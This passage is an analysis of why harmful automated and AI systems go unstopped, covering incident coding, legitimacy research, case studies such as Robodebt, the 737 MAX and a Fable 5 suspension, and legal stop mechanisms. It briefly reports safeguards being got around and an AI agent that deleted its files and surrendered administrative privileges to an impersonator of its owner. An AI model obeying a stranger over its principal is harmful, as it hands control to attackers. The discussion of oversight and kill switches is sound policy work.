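| Two Sigma | Apparent performance of models | $170 million lost by some clients, as alleged | Staff reports of weak controls, about 2019 | About four years | Two Sigma | Trigger: nobody but the accused knew of any harm |
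| Jane Street | Trading profit | Disputed; alleged gains of 48.4 billion rupees | Press reports, April 2024 | 15 months | India's market regulator | Trigger: proof of why the firm traded |
| Meta | Predicted engagement | Disputed; teenagers' mental health | Staff research, 2019 | No stop; limits on use agreed in 2026 | State attorneys general | Outsiders' authority, and an agreed trigger |
| Robodebt | Savings from debts | Unlawful debts; refunds to about 381,000 people | Government lawyers' advice, late 2014 | About five years | The government, with a court case pending | Standing of the lawyers, tribunal members and recipients who objected |
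| Maven | Probably the number of targets | 157 dead at a school, by the UN mission's count | Alerts about old intelligence, before the strike | No stop; repaired while in use | Nobody | Trigger, because of secrecy; outsiders' authority |

The means of stopping never appears in the last column. Each of the six could have switched off its own system, so a better switch would have helped only Knight, and only if it had worked automatically.

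Knight was also the only one of the six losing mainly its own money. In the other cases the losses fell on clients, small traders, teenagers, welfare recipients and schoolchildren, while the figure that managers followed usually looked healthy. Legitimacy isn't needed to explain this pattern, because an organization of any standing will stop losing its own money sooner than it stops losing other people's. Knight's losses were also the fastest and the easiest to see, which could also explain why it stopped sooner. But who bore the losses still predicts the delays better than the organization's standing does. Meta had lost much of the public's trust by 2021, and its feed has run for longer since the first warning than any other system in the table.

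### A count of 1,213 AI incidents

Six organizations are too few to separate one explanation from another, but Perez has studied a much larger set of incidents. He used the May 2026 version of the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit's public catalog of reported harms and near misses. He developed his classification rules on 80 incidents and had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, independently classify the other 1,400. The models judged whether AI was central to the harm, what stopped the system, if anything did, and whether it could have been stopped. Perez resolved their disagreements by his own judgment or by a procedure he had fixed in advance. He dropped 187 incidents in which AI was incidental, which left 1,213.

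| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| **No stop** | **972** |
| No one had the legal authority to require a stop | 506 |
| The technology to stop the system did not exist | 126 |
| A stop was available, but nobody used it | 340 |
| **A stop** | **241** |
| A private organization withdrew or suspended the system | 76 |
| An agency or other executive body ordered it | 58 |
| A court ordered it | 41 |
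| A platform or cloud provider cut it off | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in control worked in time | 32 |

The legitimacy claim is about people who could have stopped a system and didn't. Only 340 incidents, about a third of those in which the system wasn't stopped, clearly fit that description. In the other 632, by Perez's coding, a gap in the law or the technology is enough to explain the outcome. The figure of 340 may also be too high, because the two models disagreed in 273 cases about whether a stop was available, and Perez counted it as available where no other rule applied.

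Perez's main example of a legal gap, COMPAS, shows why that distinction matters. American courts have used this program in bail and sentencing decisions to score how likely a defendant is to commit another crime. In 2016 the news organization ProPublica reported that its scores were skewed against Black defendants, which the developer disputed. The same year, Wisconsin's Supreme Court let judges keep using the scores at sentencing, with some cautions. Perez classifies COMPAS as a legal gap because no institution was responsible for reviewing, suspending or withdrawing it.

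But the Wisconsin court could have ruled the other way, at least for its own state. If so, the judges had a way to stop COMPAS there and chose not to use it, which would put it among the cases that legitimacy might explain. The judges may have deferred to a tool that other courts already used, or they may have found the legal challenge weak, but the case would be coded "no stop" either way.

The count of stops also ignores how long they took. Robodebt appears as a court-ordered stop, although the government had stopped averaging incomes eight days before the order, and years after the first warnings. Perez's rules also exclude a withdrawal that comes after the harm is complete. In 2016 a security robot at a Californian shopping mall ran into a small child, and the mall put its robots away within days. Perez does not count this as a stop, yet he counts Uber's suspension of its self-driving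 tests after a fatal crash, and the difference between the two is hard to see.

### Which systems people stop

The more autonomous a system was, the more often someone stopped it. The rate was about 18% for non-agentic tools, 23% for systems that help a person decide, and 32% for agentic systems. The pattern held after Perez accounted for the type of harm.

This is roughly what we would expect if looking like ordinary office work protects a system. A program that sorts benefit claims attracts less notice than a driverless car. But a driverless car also needs a permit, which an agency can suspend, as California did with Pony.ai in 2021. Perez says he can't tell from his evidence whether people are warier of autonomous machines or the machines are more dangerous. Only 120 of the incidents involved agentic systems, and the models agreed less about how autonomous a system was than about what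 had stopped it.

Deepfakes account for many of the cases classified as legal gaps. Perez's rules classify harm from AI-generated content on platforms this way because the law mainly lacks a duty to remove the content and a remedy that works across borders. Perez also acknowledges in the rules that nobody can reliably screen such content in advance, which could equally be called a technical gap. Both models cited the deepfake rule in 249 of the 506 legal cases. If those 249 counted as technical, the legal share would fall from 80% to 41%. Perez ran a narrower check, reversing the 78 cases that the rule had settled after a disagreement, and the share fell to 68% at the lowest.

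The deepfakes also count against the legitimacy claim, because many of the people who make fake videos to deceive or humiliate others are presumably strangers with no institutional standing, and nobody stopped them in these cases either.

The coding is more reliable on some questions than others. In 80% of incidents, the models agreed on what had stopped the system, if anything, but because "no stop" was so common, they would have agreed on more than 60% by chance. They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a stop was possible. Perez reviewed 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed and changed the coding of five. The broad result that most incidents had no stop seems more reliable than these figures suggest, since it held for 83% of the 677 incidents that both models coded identically.

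The database contains only reported harms, and it overrepresents recent and conspicuous ones. Faults that an engineer notices and quietly shuts off are seldom included, so stops look rarer than they are. The opposite omission matters more here, because harm that resembles normal business may go unreported when a respected institution's system causes it. The database would then be missing exactly the cases that the claim describes.

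Perez also didn't measure legitimacy, which wasn't his subject. Someone could add it to his data by sorting the operators into government bodies, licensed firms, startups and anonymous individuals, then recording the number of days between the first credible warning and the stop. Until someone does this, we can't tell from his 80% figure whether legitimacy explains a great deal or nothing.

### What prestige does in court

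Sociologists have measured the effects of an organization's standing directly, though not with automated systems. In *Order in the Court*, McDonnell and King (2018) examined 556 jury verdicts in employment discrimination cases against large American companies between 1998 and 2008, of which 297 went against the company. They measured status by each company's score in *Fortune*'s survey of admired companies, in which executives and analysts rate firms. After controlling for size, profits, type of discrimination and several other factors, they found that a company one standard deviation above the average score had about a 10% lower probability of losing than one equally far below it.

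Once a jury had found a company liable, high status meant higher punitive damages. McDonnell and King's model predicts damages of about $3.1 million for a high-status company and $1.3 million for a low-status one. A place on *Fortune*'s separate list of good employers did not help a company avoid liability, but a strong position on that list was associated with damages of about $3.6 million, compared with $1.3 million for a weak one. McDonnell and King attribute both results to jurors' expectations. While the facts are in doubt, jurors assume that an admired company behaved well, and they feel betrayed when it turns out that it didn't.

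This is good evidence for the burden-of-proof route, but it also shows a limit, since the advantage disappears once wrongdoing is established. India's regulator seems to have acted similarly, turning against Jane Street only after the firm allegedly ignored a warning.

There are reasons to treat the 10% figure cautiously. Admired companies may win more often because they discriminate less, and McDonnell and King could not observe who had actually discriminated. They cite an earlier baseball study by Kim and King (2014) that largely avoids this problem because cameras record where each pitch goes. It found that umpires still made more favorable calls for high-status pitchers. Larger companies also won more often regardless of status, probably because they had greater resources. And every company in the sample was big enough for *Fortune* to survey, so the study compares admired corporations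 with less admired ones, not with obscure firms.

Judges respond to procedures as well as to names. *When organizations rule* (Edelman, Krieger and colleagues, 2011) analyzed a random sample of 1,024 federal court opinions on employment discrimination from 1965 to 1999. Over that period, judges increasingly treated the mere existence of grievance procedures and anti-harassment policies as a sign that an employer had not discriminated. They were most likely to defer when the plaintiffs lacked clout and when the legal theory required them to judge something about the employer that they could not observe.

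Robodebt met both conditions. The complainants had little influence, and the Ombudsman was judging a department's internal reasoning largely from what the department chose to supply. Knight's annual certificate and the human approval of Maven's targets are similarly reassuring procedures. But deferring to a procedure is different from deferring to a prestigious organization, because even an obscure company can quickly write an anti-harassment policy. If procedures are what reassure overseers, any organization that adopts them can get the same protection. Meyer and Rowan would reply that adopting such procedures is a large part of how organizations become legitimate.

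*Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness* (Singh, Tucker and House, 1986), the oldest of the three studies, examines why young organizations die more often than old ones. Among voluntary social service organizations, it found more support for explaining this by a lack of external legitimacy than by poor internal coordination. The finding has some bearing on harmful systems, because an organization that survives can keep running them. But the connection is weak, since a charity can last for decades and still cancel a bad program within a week.

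None of the three studies measured how long it took to stop something. McDonnell and King come nearest, but the outcome in their cases was a payment, usually made long after the discrimination.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In March 2019 the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) grounded the 737 MAX, the newest airliner from Boeing, one of the country's most important manufacturers. FAA's *Boeing 737 MAX Timeline* (2022) dates the emergency order to March 13. Flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the plane's nose down without a command from the pilots, had contributed to two crashes that killed 346 people, the second of them three days before the order. The FAA acted on preliminary evidence. If legitimacy gave strong protection, authorities would rarely halt a system inside a well-regarded organization.

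The grounding came 135 days after the first crash, in Indonesia on October 29, 2018. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA issued a safety directive on November 7 and completed a risk analysis on December 3. According to Roll Call's *FAA review predicted fatalities after first Boeing 737 Max crash* (2019), the analysis predicted at least 15 more fatal crashes over the lifetime of a fleet of 4,800 aircraft if nobody fixed the flaw. AIN's *FAA Projected MCAS Could Cause 15 More Max Crashes* (2019) says the agency concluded that 99 out of 100 crews would react correctly within ten seconds.

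Fifteen crashes would average one every two or three years, according to The Columbian's *Independent report recommends changes after FAA's faulty 737 MAX risk assessment*. Boeing aimed to have new software ready by April 12, 2019, 130 days after the analysis. At that rate, the chance of another fatal crash in the meantime was about one in seven, or somewhat less because airlines had received only a fraction of the 4,800 planes. The FAA let the planes keep flying even though it had a written estimate of the danger and the means and authority to ground them.

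Trust in Boeing is part of the explanation. The FAA handed final approval of MCAS back to Boeing late in the certification process, according to the Insurance Journal's (2020) report on an inquiry by the government's inspector general. A regulator would be unlikely to let a manufacturer with no track record approve its own flight controls. The agency's engineers examined the software in detail only after the first crash, and some of them only then learned how all of it worked. They asked Boeing detailed questions in early January, according to The Columbian's *Watchdog highlights weaknesses in FAA oversight*, and their report was still under management review when the second plane crashed.

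The other explanations also have some merit. Aerospace America reported that Steve Dickson, who headed the FAA by the time Congress held hearings, defended the decision by saying the agency had believed the November directive was sufficient. If 99 crews in 100 really could have coped, that belief was a defensible view of a disputed risk. Grounding the plane would also have stranded passengers and cost airlines a lot of money.

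The response to the second crash is more telling. China grounded the MAX on March 11 and the European Union on March 12, while the FAA was still saying that the plane was airworthy. All three were judging the same aircraft in the same few days, and the regulator that had worked most closely with Boeing was among the last to act. This comes closer to a controlled experiment than anything in the six case histories, but it isn't one, because the FAA may have wanted better data and China was in a trade dispute with the United States.

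### Uber and Fable 5

Uber halted its own self-driving system after one of its test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona, on the evening of March 18, 2018. The National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), describes the car as a Volvo that Uber had fitted with an experimental driving system. Uber suspended its road tests the next day. Two months later it closed its Arizona operation, eliminating about 300 jobs, according to KQED. METRO Magazine noted that Uber still planned limited testing in Pittsburgh and two California cities.

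Uber lost much less by stopping than Boeing's customers did. Its cars were prototypes, few people depended on them, and nobody could dispute that a woman had died. Uber had also just been through a year of scandals, so it is a weak example of a respected organization. The NTSB later identified the company's "inadequate safety culture" as a safety issue, along with the need for risk management requirements when companies test automated vehicles on public roads. So although Uber halted its cars within a day of the death, it had been running them without adequate precautions, and no rule had required it to do better.

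The halt to Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 was almost as quick, and no one had shown that the model harmed anybody. Anthropic released it on June 9 as a version of its most capable model with extra safeguards against use in cyberattacks. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that on the evening of June 11 Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, told officials its researchers had got around those safeguards. At least five other companies also called. The next day the government gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take down Fable 5 and its less restricted sibling, Mythos 5, then issued the export-control order that led the company to withdraw both. Users lost access at about 10 p.m., roughly a day after Amazon's warning.

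Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) objected that the reported technique found only minor, already known flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company's later tests confirmed that several weaker models could find the same flaws. By then the company had trained a filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and access returned the next day. Anthropic is an interested party, but the government has not published a finding to compare with its account.

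This case looks like the legitimacy claim in reverse, with officials using thin evidence to stop a company they distrust. It appears to contradict the claim because Anthropic was a prominent company with hundreds of millions of users, yet the burden of proof fell on it from the start. But Anthropic had poor standing with the people who made the decision. "Everybody said Anthropic was a bad actor," an administration official told Axios in *They screwed us* (2026), adding that those who had argued for giving the company a chance were now having second thoughts.

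This is weak evidence, however, because the government also restrained OpenAI, with which it had no such quarrel. Perez recounts that OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-5.6 that same month at the administration's request, under protest. Officials told Axios that Mythos concerned them because it was more capable than other models. The political quarrel was also narrower than a loss of legitimacy in Suchman's sense, since Anthropic's customers still regarded it as a proper company.

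Who made the accusation may have mattered as much as who was accused. Axios reports that Amazon's chief executive personally called the Treasury secretary. Officials acted on his company's warning within a day, whereas Robodebt's recipients had been winning tribunal decisions for three years before the government stopped averaging. Edelman and colleagues found the same asymmetry in court, where judges deferred to employers when plaintiffs lacked clout. An organization can therefore seem well protected only because its victims are people officials don't listen to.

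### How the rival explanations fare

A lack of technical means to stop the optimizer explains very little in the six case histories. It matters more for the agentic systems in Perez's data, where technology was the missing element in 30 of the 35 incidents that had no available stop. It also matters more for suppliers such as Anthropic, which could not switch off the copies of Claude that the military was running.

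A lack of legal power explains much of why outsiders did not stop these systems. It kept the UN mission from halting Maven and limited what American officials could do about Meta's feed. It does not explain why the owners failed to act, since they needed nobody's permission. It also does not explain the delays by India's regulator and the FAA, which both had emergency powers but waited some months before using them. Legitimacy could still influence the laws themselves, for example if legislators give armies and established industries more latitude out of respect. The case histories contain no direct evidence of this, and lobbying could produce the same laws.

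Disputed harm best explains Jane Street before February 2025 and much of the delay over Meta. It is a poor explanation for Robodebt, where the legal answer hardly changed between 2014 and 2019, and for Maven after the strike, when the damage was plain. Organizations can also prolong a dispute, which weakens disputed harm as an alternative explanation to legitimacy. Meta ended the study that might have helped settle its dispute, and the Pentagon has kept its inquiry secret.

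Real benefits matter most in the cases of the 737 MAX and Maven. Both did useful work that nothing else could immediately replace, so a reasonable official could have kept either in use while engineers repaired it. That reasoning does not justify keeping Robodebt, since the government later had to refund or cancel debts it had no right to collect.

The original list of rival explanations omitted a simpler one, that the owners wanted what their systems produced, as Meta's executives and Australian ministers did. This accounts for more of the delay in the table than any other, and it applies equally to disreputable organizations.

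Legitimacy better explains the behavior of overseers who had no stake in the output, such as the Ombudsman with Robodebt and the FAA with MCAS. Each relied on an established body for something it could have checked. These episodes may also have ordinary causes. Officials deceived the Ombudsman, and the FAA may have been short of staff. But overworked people still have to decide what to leave unchecked, and they tend to skip whatever comes from a source they trust.

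### Choosing cases by their outcome

The six organizations are in the table because they were well established and their systems did harm, or allegedly did. Cases chosen for having both features can't show that one caused the other, however many there are. An example with invented numbers shows why.

| | Harmful systems | Stopped promptly | Left running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted organizations | 900 | 720 (80%) | 180 |
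| Operators without standing | 100 | 50 (50%) | 50 |

In this example, accepted organizations are much better at stopping their systems. Yet they own 180 of the 230 systems left running, or 78%, because they run most of the systems overall. A researcher who collected only the failures would find that most came from accepted organizations, and might conclude that acceptance was the cause.

Uneven documentation makes the bias worse. The public knows what Knight's staff saw at 9:30 and what a government lawyer wrote in 2014 because a regulator and a Royal Commission could demand the records. Anonymous operators abroad don't face such inquiries, so less is known about them. The 737 MAX, Uber and Fable 5 cases are biased the other way, since they were included because somebody did stop them. They show that legitimacy doesn't give complete protection, but they can't show how often it gives partial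 protection.

A fair test would start with every credible warning that one regulator received over several years. Researchers could record how well known each firm was and how long the regulator took to stop it, then control for the size of the harm and the strength of the evidence. Stock exchanges and aviation authorities already keep records of this kind. The closest existing evidence is the comparison between Jane Street and the two little-known Indian firms, which rests on only two orders.

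## Where such systems can still be stopped

In the case histories, people spent much of the delay arguing about whether a system was doing harm or what its owner intended. Stopping such a system sooner requires a reason to act that takes less time to establish. An exchange's computer can halt trading because a price has moved too far, whereas a court needs proof of wrongdoing, injury and cause before it awards damages. Rules about what data a system may use, and temporary orders based on an apparent case, fall between these two.

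### Limits that ignore intent

In the flash crash of May 6, 2010, American share prices collapsed and then mostly recovered within about half an hour that afternoon. A fund manager's program for selling E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, helped set off the crash. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price or time.

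The program used trading volume as a proxy for how much selling the market could absorb, and the proxy failed when high-frequency traders began passing contracts back and forth among themselves. Suppose 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute, so the program sells 1,800 in the next. If the traders' back-and-forth then doubles the volume to 40,000, the program sells 3,600, even though no new buyers have arrived.

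At 2:45:28 p.m. an automatic control at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. FIA, a futures industry association, says the control is meant to interrupt a cascade of stop-loss orders, instructions to sell once the price falls to a set level. New orders can arrive during the pause and trade against the ones already waiting. Prices then steadied and began to rise. The exchange had not identified the seller or asked what it was doing. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* reports that the program kept selling until 2:51.

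The exchange's owner, CME Group (2010), credits the pause with the recovery. CME has an interest in saying so, and buyers might have returned anyway, but the timing supports its claim. The pause didn't fully restore the market, since FIA reports that far fewer orders were waiting after it than before the crash. It also covered only one exchange. *Market Microstructure Knowledge Needed for Controlling an Intra-Day Trading Process* (2013) notes that few other trading venues had circuit breakers, and that most traders watched a combined price feed that didn't show which venues had frozen.

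Regulators therefore made the halts uniform. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) reported that, under rules the SEC approved in June 2010, a 10% move in a stock's price within five minutes stopped trading in it across all US markets. The LULD Plan Operating Committee's *Annual Report for 2025* (2026) describes the present version. A large company's share can normally trade only within 5% of its average price over the previous five minutes. If the best quote stays at the edge of that band for 15 seconds, trading pauses for five minutes. This happened 10,763 times in 2025, or about 43 times per trading day. A pause requires no suspicion of wrongdoing, and it applies regardless of the reputation of the trading system's owner.

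However, price limits would have done little in the case histories. They reduced the damage from Knight's router but did not stop the router. On January 17, 2024, Jane Street's buying coincided with a rise of about 1.3% in the Indian bank index, far too small a move to trigger a halt.

A working limit on the firm's own trading would have stopped Knight. WilmerHale's *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC* explains that the US market access rule requires brokers to have controls against erroneous orders, duplicate orders, and orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The rule already applied to Knight, but Knight's limit was not connected to anything. A European Union regulation in force since 2018 goes further by requiring algorithmic trading firms to have a "kill functionality" that can immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders. Compliance staff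 must always be able to use it or reach someone who can, and monitoring systems must raise alerts within five seconds. Canceling orders would not have helped Knight much, because its orders were being filled so quickly. But the regulation would have required Knight to decide in advance who could act, which Knight had not done.

Outside finance, an automatic limit needs a number that changes when harm occurs and that the system isn't already optimizing. In Robodebt, Human Services could have used the share of debts that reviewers and tribunals set aside, and programmed its system to stop issuing notices when that share passed a threshold. Meta has no comparable number for teenagers' mental health, which is partly why its settlement limits hours of use instead.

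### Limits on what goes in

Another approach is to restrict what data a system may use. An inspector then only has to show that the system used forbidden data. The US case against RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords, is an example.

The Justice Department and eight states sued RealPage in August 2024, alleging that competing landlords gave it private data on their rents and vacancies, which its software used in recommendations to all of them. A landlord with ten empty apartments would normally cut the rent to fill them. If the software has data showing that the building across the street is holding its rents steady, it can recommend that the landlord keep the rent where it is. A tenant sees only a quoted rent, which looks like any other. RealPage denied wrongdoing and said that landlords were free to reject its recommendations.

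In November 2025, RealPage and the U.S. Justice Department proposed a settlement. RealPage would stop using competitors' private data when calculating rents, and any private data used to train its models would have to be at least a year old. The models could not account for local differences within a state. The company would also change features that discouraged landlords from lowering rents, and accept a court-appointed monitor. It admitted no wrongdoing, paid no penalty to the government and could keep selling the software.

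The monitor can check these terms against the company's data records without working out what a fair rent would have been. But nobody knows whether rents will fall, because landlords who use the same formula on public data may still arrive at similar prices.

An input rule would have worked best in the Robodebt case. If the software had been unable to use an annual total as evidence of fortnightly income, it could not have produced the false debts. A similar rule could stop Maven from passing along a building as a target when the newest evidence about it is more than a year old, unless an analyst has checked a recent image. Two Sigma needed only to lock the parameters of approved models. But an input rule would have been useless against Jane Street, which could see the same market prices as everyone else.

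Some researchers would apply the same idea to AI in general by controlling the chips it runs on. In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) list ways for governments to track chips, inspect data centers and shut them down. They consider inspections technically ready, but say that controls built into chips do not yet have working prototypes. These measures target the most powerful models and would not have stopped Robodebt, whose simple arithmetic needed very little computing power.

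### Orders based on an apparent case

An interim order takes more proof than a data rule but much less than a final judgment. India's regulator used one to bar Jane Street. The European Commission has a similar power over large online platforms under the Digital Services Act, which requires them to assess and reduce the risks their services create. In two cases against TikTok, the Commission's speed depended heavily on what it had to prove.

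In April 2024 TikTok launched TikTok Lite in France and Spain, an app that gave people points for watching and liking videos. Users could exchange the points for vouchers. EU law required TikTok to assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and the European Commission suspected that it had not. The Commission therefore didn't have to show that the app had addicted anyone before it could act. On April 22 it opened a case and said it intended to suspend the rewards. TikTok suspended them itself two days later, and that August it made a binding commitment to withdraw them from the EU permanently.

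The case about TikTok's main app has been much slower. The Commission opened it in February 2024 and took two years to reach a preliminary finding that endless scrolling, autoplay, notifications and personalized recommendations made the app addictive, in breach of the law. TikTok rejected the finding, and it had the right to see the evidence and reply before a final decision. The Commission opened a similar case against Meta in May 2024. These cases require evidence about how a design affects users, and researchers disagree about those effects. The companies also have far more to lose than from dropping a rewards program that was a few weeks old.

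American courts can issue preliminary injunctions, temporary orders to act or stop acting. In *Winter v. Natural Resources Defense Council* (2008), the Supreme Court ruled that the person asking for one must show, among other things, that irreparable harm is likely, not just possible. The case concerned Navy sonar exercises that environmental groups said injured whales. The Court gave "great deference" to senior officers' judgment about the importance of the training. The Navy's standing openly affected whether the Court would restrain it, although the officers also knew more about naval training than the judges did. Anyone asking an American court to suspend Maven would face the same deference.

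Another obstacle, seen in Robodebt, is that a court usually needs a claimant with a live dispute. A recipient could have asked a judge to stop the department from collecting her debt while her case continued. But the department could cancel that one debt and argue that nothing remained to decide, as it tried with Madeleine Masterton.

### Orders after a finding of wrongdoing

Damages require the most proof and are the least likely to stop anything. A company can pay and continue, and Meta's feed kept running after the verdicts of March 2026. A final injunction restricts future conduct, but the losing company usually controls how to carry it out. Perez cites Apple, which a court had ordered to let app developers link to outside payment pages. Apple allowed the links, but charged a commission on purchases made through them and added a warning screen that the judge found was meant to put customers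 off. In 2025 the judge held Apple in contempt. An appeals court upheld that finding but narrowed the remedy, and the Supreme Court agreed in June 2026 to hear the case.

The US Federal Trade Commission has also ordered companies to delete models. Everalbum, a photo storage company, had trained face-recognition software on customers' pictures without proper consent. In 2021 the commission ordered it to delete any models or algorithms it had developed using the customers' biometric data, because deleting only the pictures would have left the company with the software. A later order required the drugstore chain Rite Aid to delete similar material and barred it from using facial recognition in its stores for five years.

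Perez points out that deletion is hard to verify. Someone can copy a model in minutes, and a retrained copy may be hard to recognize. Both orders relied on the company's sworn statement that it had complied. Deletion also requires proof that the company built the model improperly, which nobody has established for Meta's ranking. Deletion would have been pointless in Robodebt, because a programmer could have rewritten the averaging rule in an afternoon. A ban on use, like the one in the Rite Aid order, would have suited Robodebt better.

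### Staff who report harm

Employees often know about a problem long before outsiders can prove it. At Two Sigma, Meta and Human Services, staff raised concerns years before anyone acted. Legal protection can make it safer for employees to give evidence to outsiders, but someone else still has to order the system stopped. Frances Haugen's disclosures in 2021 led to congressional hearings and helped states build their cases against Meta, but the resulting limits on teenagers' use came five years later.

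California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, bars their developers from punishing certain employees who report a serious danger to public safety. The largest developers must also give employees a way to report such dangers anonymously within the company, and must update their directors on these reports every quarter. Perez notes that Connecticut has passed a similar law.

SB 53's new protection covers only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents, so it leaves out contractors and most other staff. The danger they report must also come from a "catastrophic risk," roughly one in which a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would not protect a Meta researcher worried about teenagers' body image or a quant worried about an open database, though other California law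 protects employees who report lawbreaking. The strike on the Minab school did kill more than 50 people, but the law's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government, so an engineer at an AI company who reported a concern about Maven would first have to show that the activity was unlawful.

The EU's whistleblower directive protects a wider group, including contractors, trainees, shareholders and job applicants. The EU's AI Act extends this protection to people who report violations of that act. But the directive covers only breaches of EU law in listed areas, so a person who reports a harmful but lawful system may have no protection. It also leaves national security and classified information to each country's own law.

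### What AI laws say about stopping

Perez examined forty instruments that govern AI, including statutes, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop something or to make stopping possible.

| Instrument | Who can stop it | Grounds | What stops |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | The organization using it; authorities can withdraw it from the market | A risk to health, safety or rights | The running system |
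| Korea, informatization act | The operator, at the request of any central agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The running system |
| Vietnam, AI law | The developer, the provider or a state agency | A serious incident | The running system |
| Korea, AI act | The operator, on a minister's order | A violation found by an investigation | The service |
| China, 2023 measures | The provider or regulators | Illegal content, or refusal to correct a violation | Content or the service |
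| China, 2026 measures on human-like AI | The provider or regulators | A major security threat, or refusal to correct a violation | The service |
| California AI Transparency Act | The provider | A licensee has disabled the system's labeling of AI content | One licensee's use |

The count slightly understates how far the law provides for stopping AI. The forty include thirteen similar state laws on companion chatbots, none of which requires a stop, and counting them as one would make it seven of 28. More importantly, Perez left out laws that govern existing activities in which people now use AI, such as the market access rule, aviation law and the securities law behind the Jane Street order. These contain some of the strongest stopping powers. His survey shows that lawmakers have done little about stopping AI as such, but a bank or an airline may still be easy to stop under the laws of its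 own industry.

The EU AI Act has the most detailed provisions for stopping such systems. Article 14(4)(e) requires high-risk systems to let a human overseer interrupt them with a stop button or similar procedure, so that they "come to a halt in a safe state." Article 26(5) requires the organization using such a system to suspend it if there is reason to think that using it as instructed presents a risk. Article 93(1)(c) lets the European Commission require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. No public authority can press the stop button itself. Under Article 26(5), the organization that benefits from the system decides whether it is dangerous, so a department like Human Services would have been judging its own scheme.

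In 2026 the EU also moved to postpone the duties on high-risk systems from August 2 of that year to December 2, 2027 for uses such as hiring and welfare, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Commission's powers over general-purpose models have applied since August 2026.

Even in full force, the high-risk rules would probably not cover any of the case histories, had they happened in Europe. The act's list of high-risk uses includes neither share trading nor social media feeds. It includes decisions to grant or reclaim welfare benefits, but the act isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people, which is how Robodebt's averaging worked. The act also exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes, which would exclude Maven.

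### Perez's proposals

Perez wants the law to require every company that controls part of an agentic system to maintain a way of stopping that part. He identifies six places where someone can intervene: the model, its connections to other software, the server running the agent, the servers running the model, the chips and the power supply. If the developer cuts off the model's output, other programs may still carry out instructions the model has already sent.

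He also proposes an emergency power to order cloud companies and other computing suppliers to interrupt a dangerous agent. Each order would state its reasons, expire after a short period unless renewed, and set conditions for restarting. Organizations that use AI would get access to the developer's test procedures. If they sent a regulator credible evidence of danger, the regulator would have to decide by a deadline and give reasons. That last proposal would have mattered in Robodebt, where the Ombudsman could leave legality out of its report.

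The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 but not yet passed, contains part of this plan. It would let the Secretary of Homeland Security order AI developers to slow, suspend or shut down a system after certain incidents. The company could ask for reconsideration within 48 hours and would get an answer within five days, but the order would stay in force during the review.

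One objection is that most of these proposals address a problem that didn't arise in the case histories. A duty to keep a working off switch would not have made Australian ministers want to use it on Robodebt. Perez's own data support such a duty mainly for agentic systems, which usually lacked the necessary technology.

Spreading the power to stop a system more widely also gives attackers more to exploit. In 2017 investigators at a Saudi petrochemical plant found malware that attackers had built to reprogram the plant's emergency shutdown system. Perez also describes an AI agent that shut itself down, deleted its files and handed over its administrative privileges because a stranger had changed his display name to match the owner's. He wants the law to require proof of identity and authority for every stop command, and to keep the checks outside the agent's control.

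The emergency power is the most troubling part because a government that can make cloud companies cut off an agent can use the same power against its critics or its friends' competitors. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge that the controls they describe would be a "significant expansion of international governmental authority." The quarrel between Anthropic and the administration that halted Fable 5 shows that the risk is not remote. Expiry dates and court review would limit abuse, but a company could lose many of its customers in the week before a judge rules.

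### When stopping is the mistake

Stopping a system abruptly can kill people even when everyone agrees that it should be stopped. On July 5, 2013, an engineer parked a train carrying 7.7 million liters of crude oil on a slope above Lac-Mégantic, Quebec. He set too few hand brakes to hold it, so the train also depended on air brakes powered by a running locomotive. That night the locomotive caught fire, and firefighters cut its fuel and switched off its electrical breakers, as railway instructions directed. With the engine off, the air brakes gradually lost pressure, and the train rolled into the town and exploded, killing 47 people.

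An overbroad stop can do economic damage. After the Deepwater Horizon oil rig exploded in 2010, the US government suspended deepwater drilling for six months. A judge blocked the suspension because it treated every rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government withdrew it and issued another to the same effect. Perez cites estimates that about 60,000 jobs disappeared on the Gulf Coast and that deepwater permits fell by 71%, though the spill itself must account for some of that loss.

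Small false alarms also add up. One British rail company recorded 219 malicious uses of its passenger alarms in 2018, which caused more than 4,100 minutes of delay.

A simple calculation can help decide how much evidence a temporary stop should require. Let *p* be the probability that a system is doing harm, *H* the harm it would then do if left running for the length of the pause, and *C* the harm caused by pausing it. The pause is worthwhile if *pH* > *C*, or *p* > *C/H*. Suppose a month's pause in a debt program would cost A$1 million in delays and staff time, and a month of false debts would do A$20 million of harm. The pause is then worthwhile if the chance that the debts are false is above 5%. Pausing a hospital's medication software might do as much harm as the fault itself. In that case no amount of evidence would justify switching it off, and engineers would have to repair it while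 it ran.

The owner's reputation affects *p*, since a careful organization is less likely to be doing harm, but it does not change the other two quantities. The department would have lost little by pausing Robodebt, because it could have collected any genuine debts later. So the legal doubts of 2014 would have justified a pause, even to an official who thought the department was probably right.

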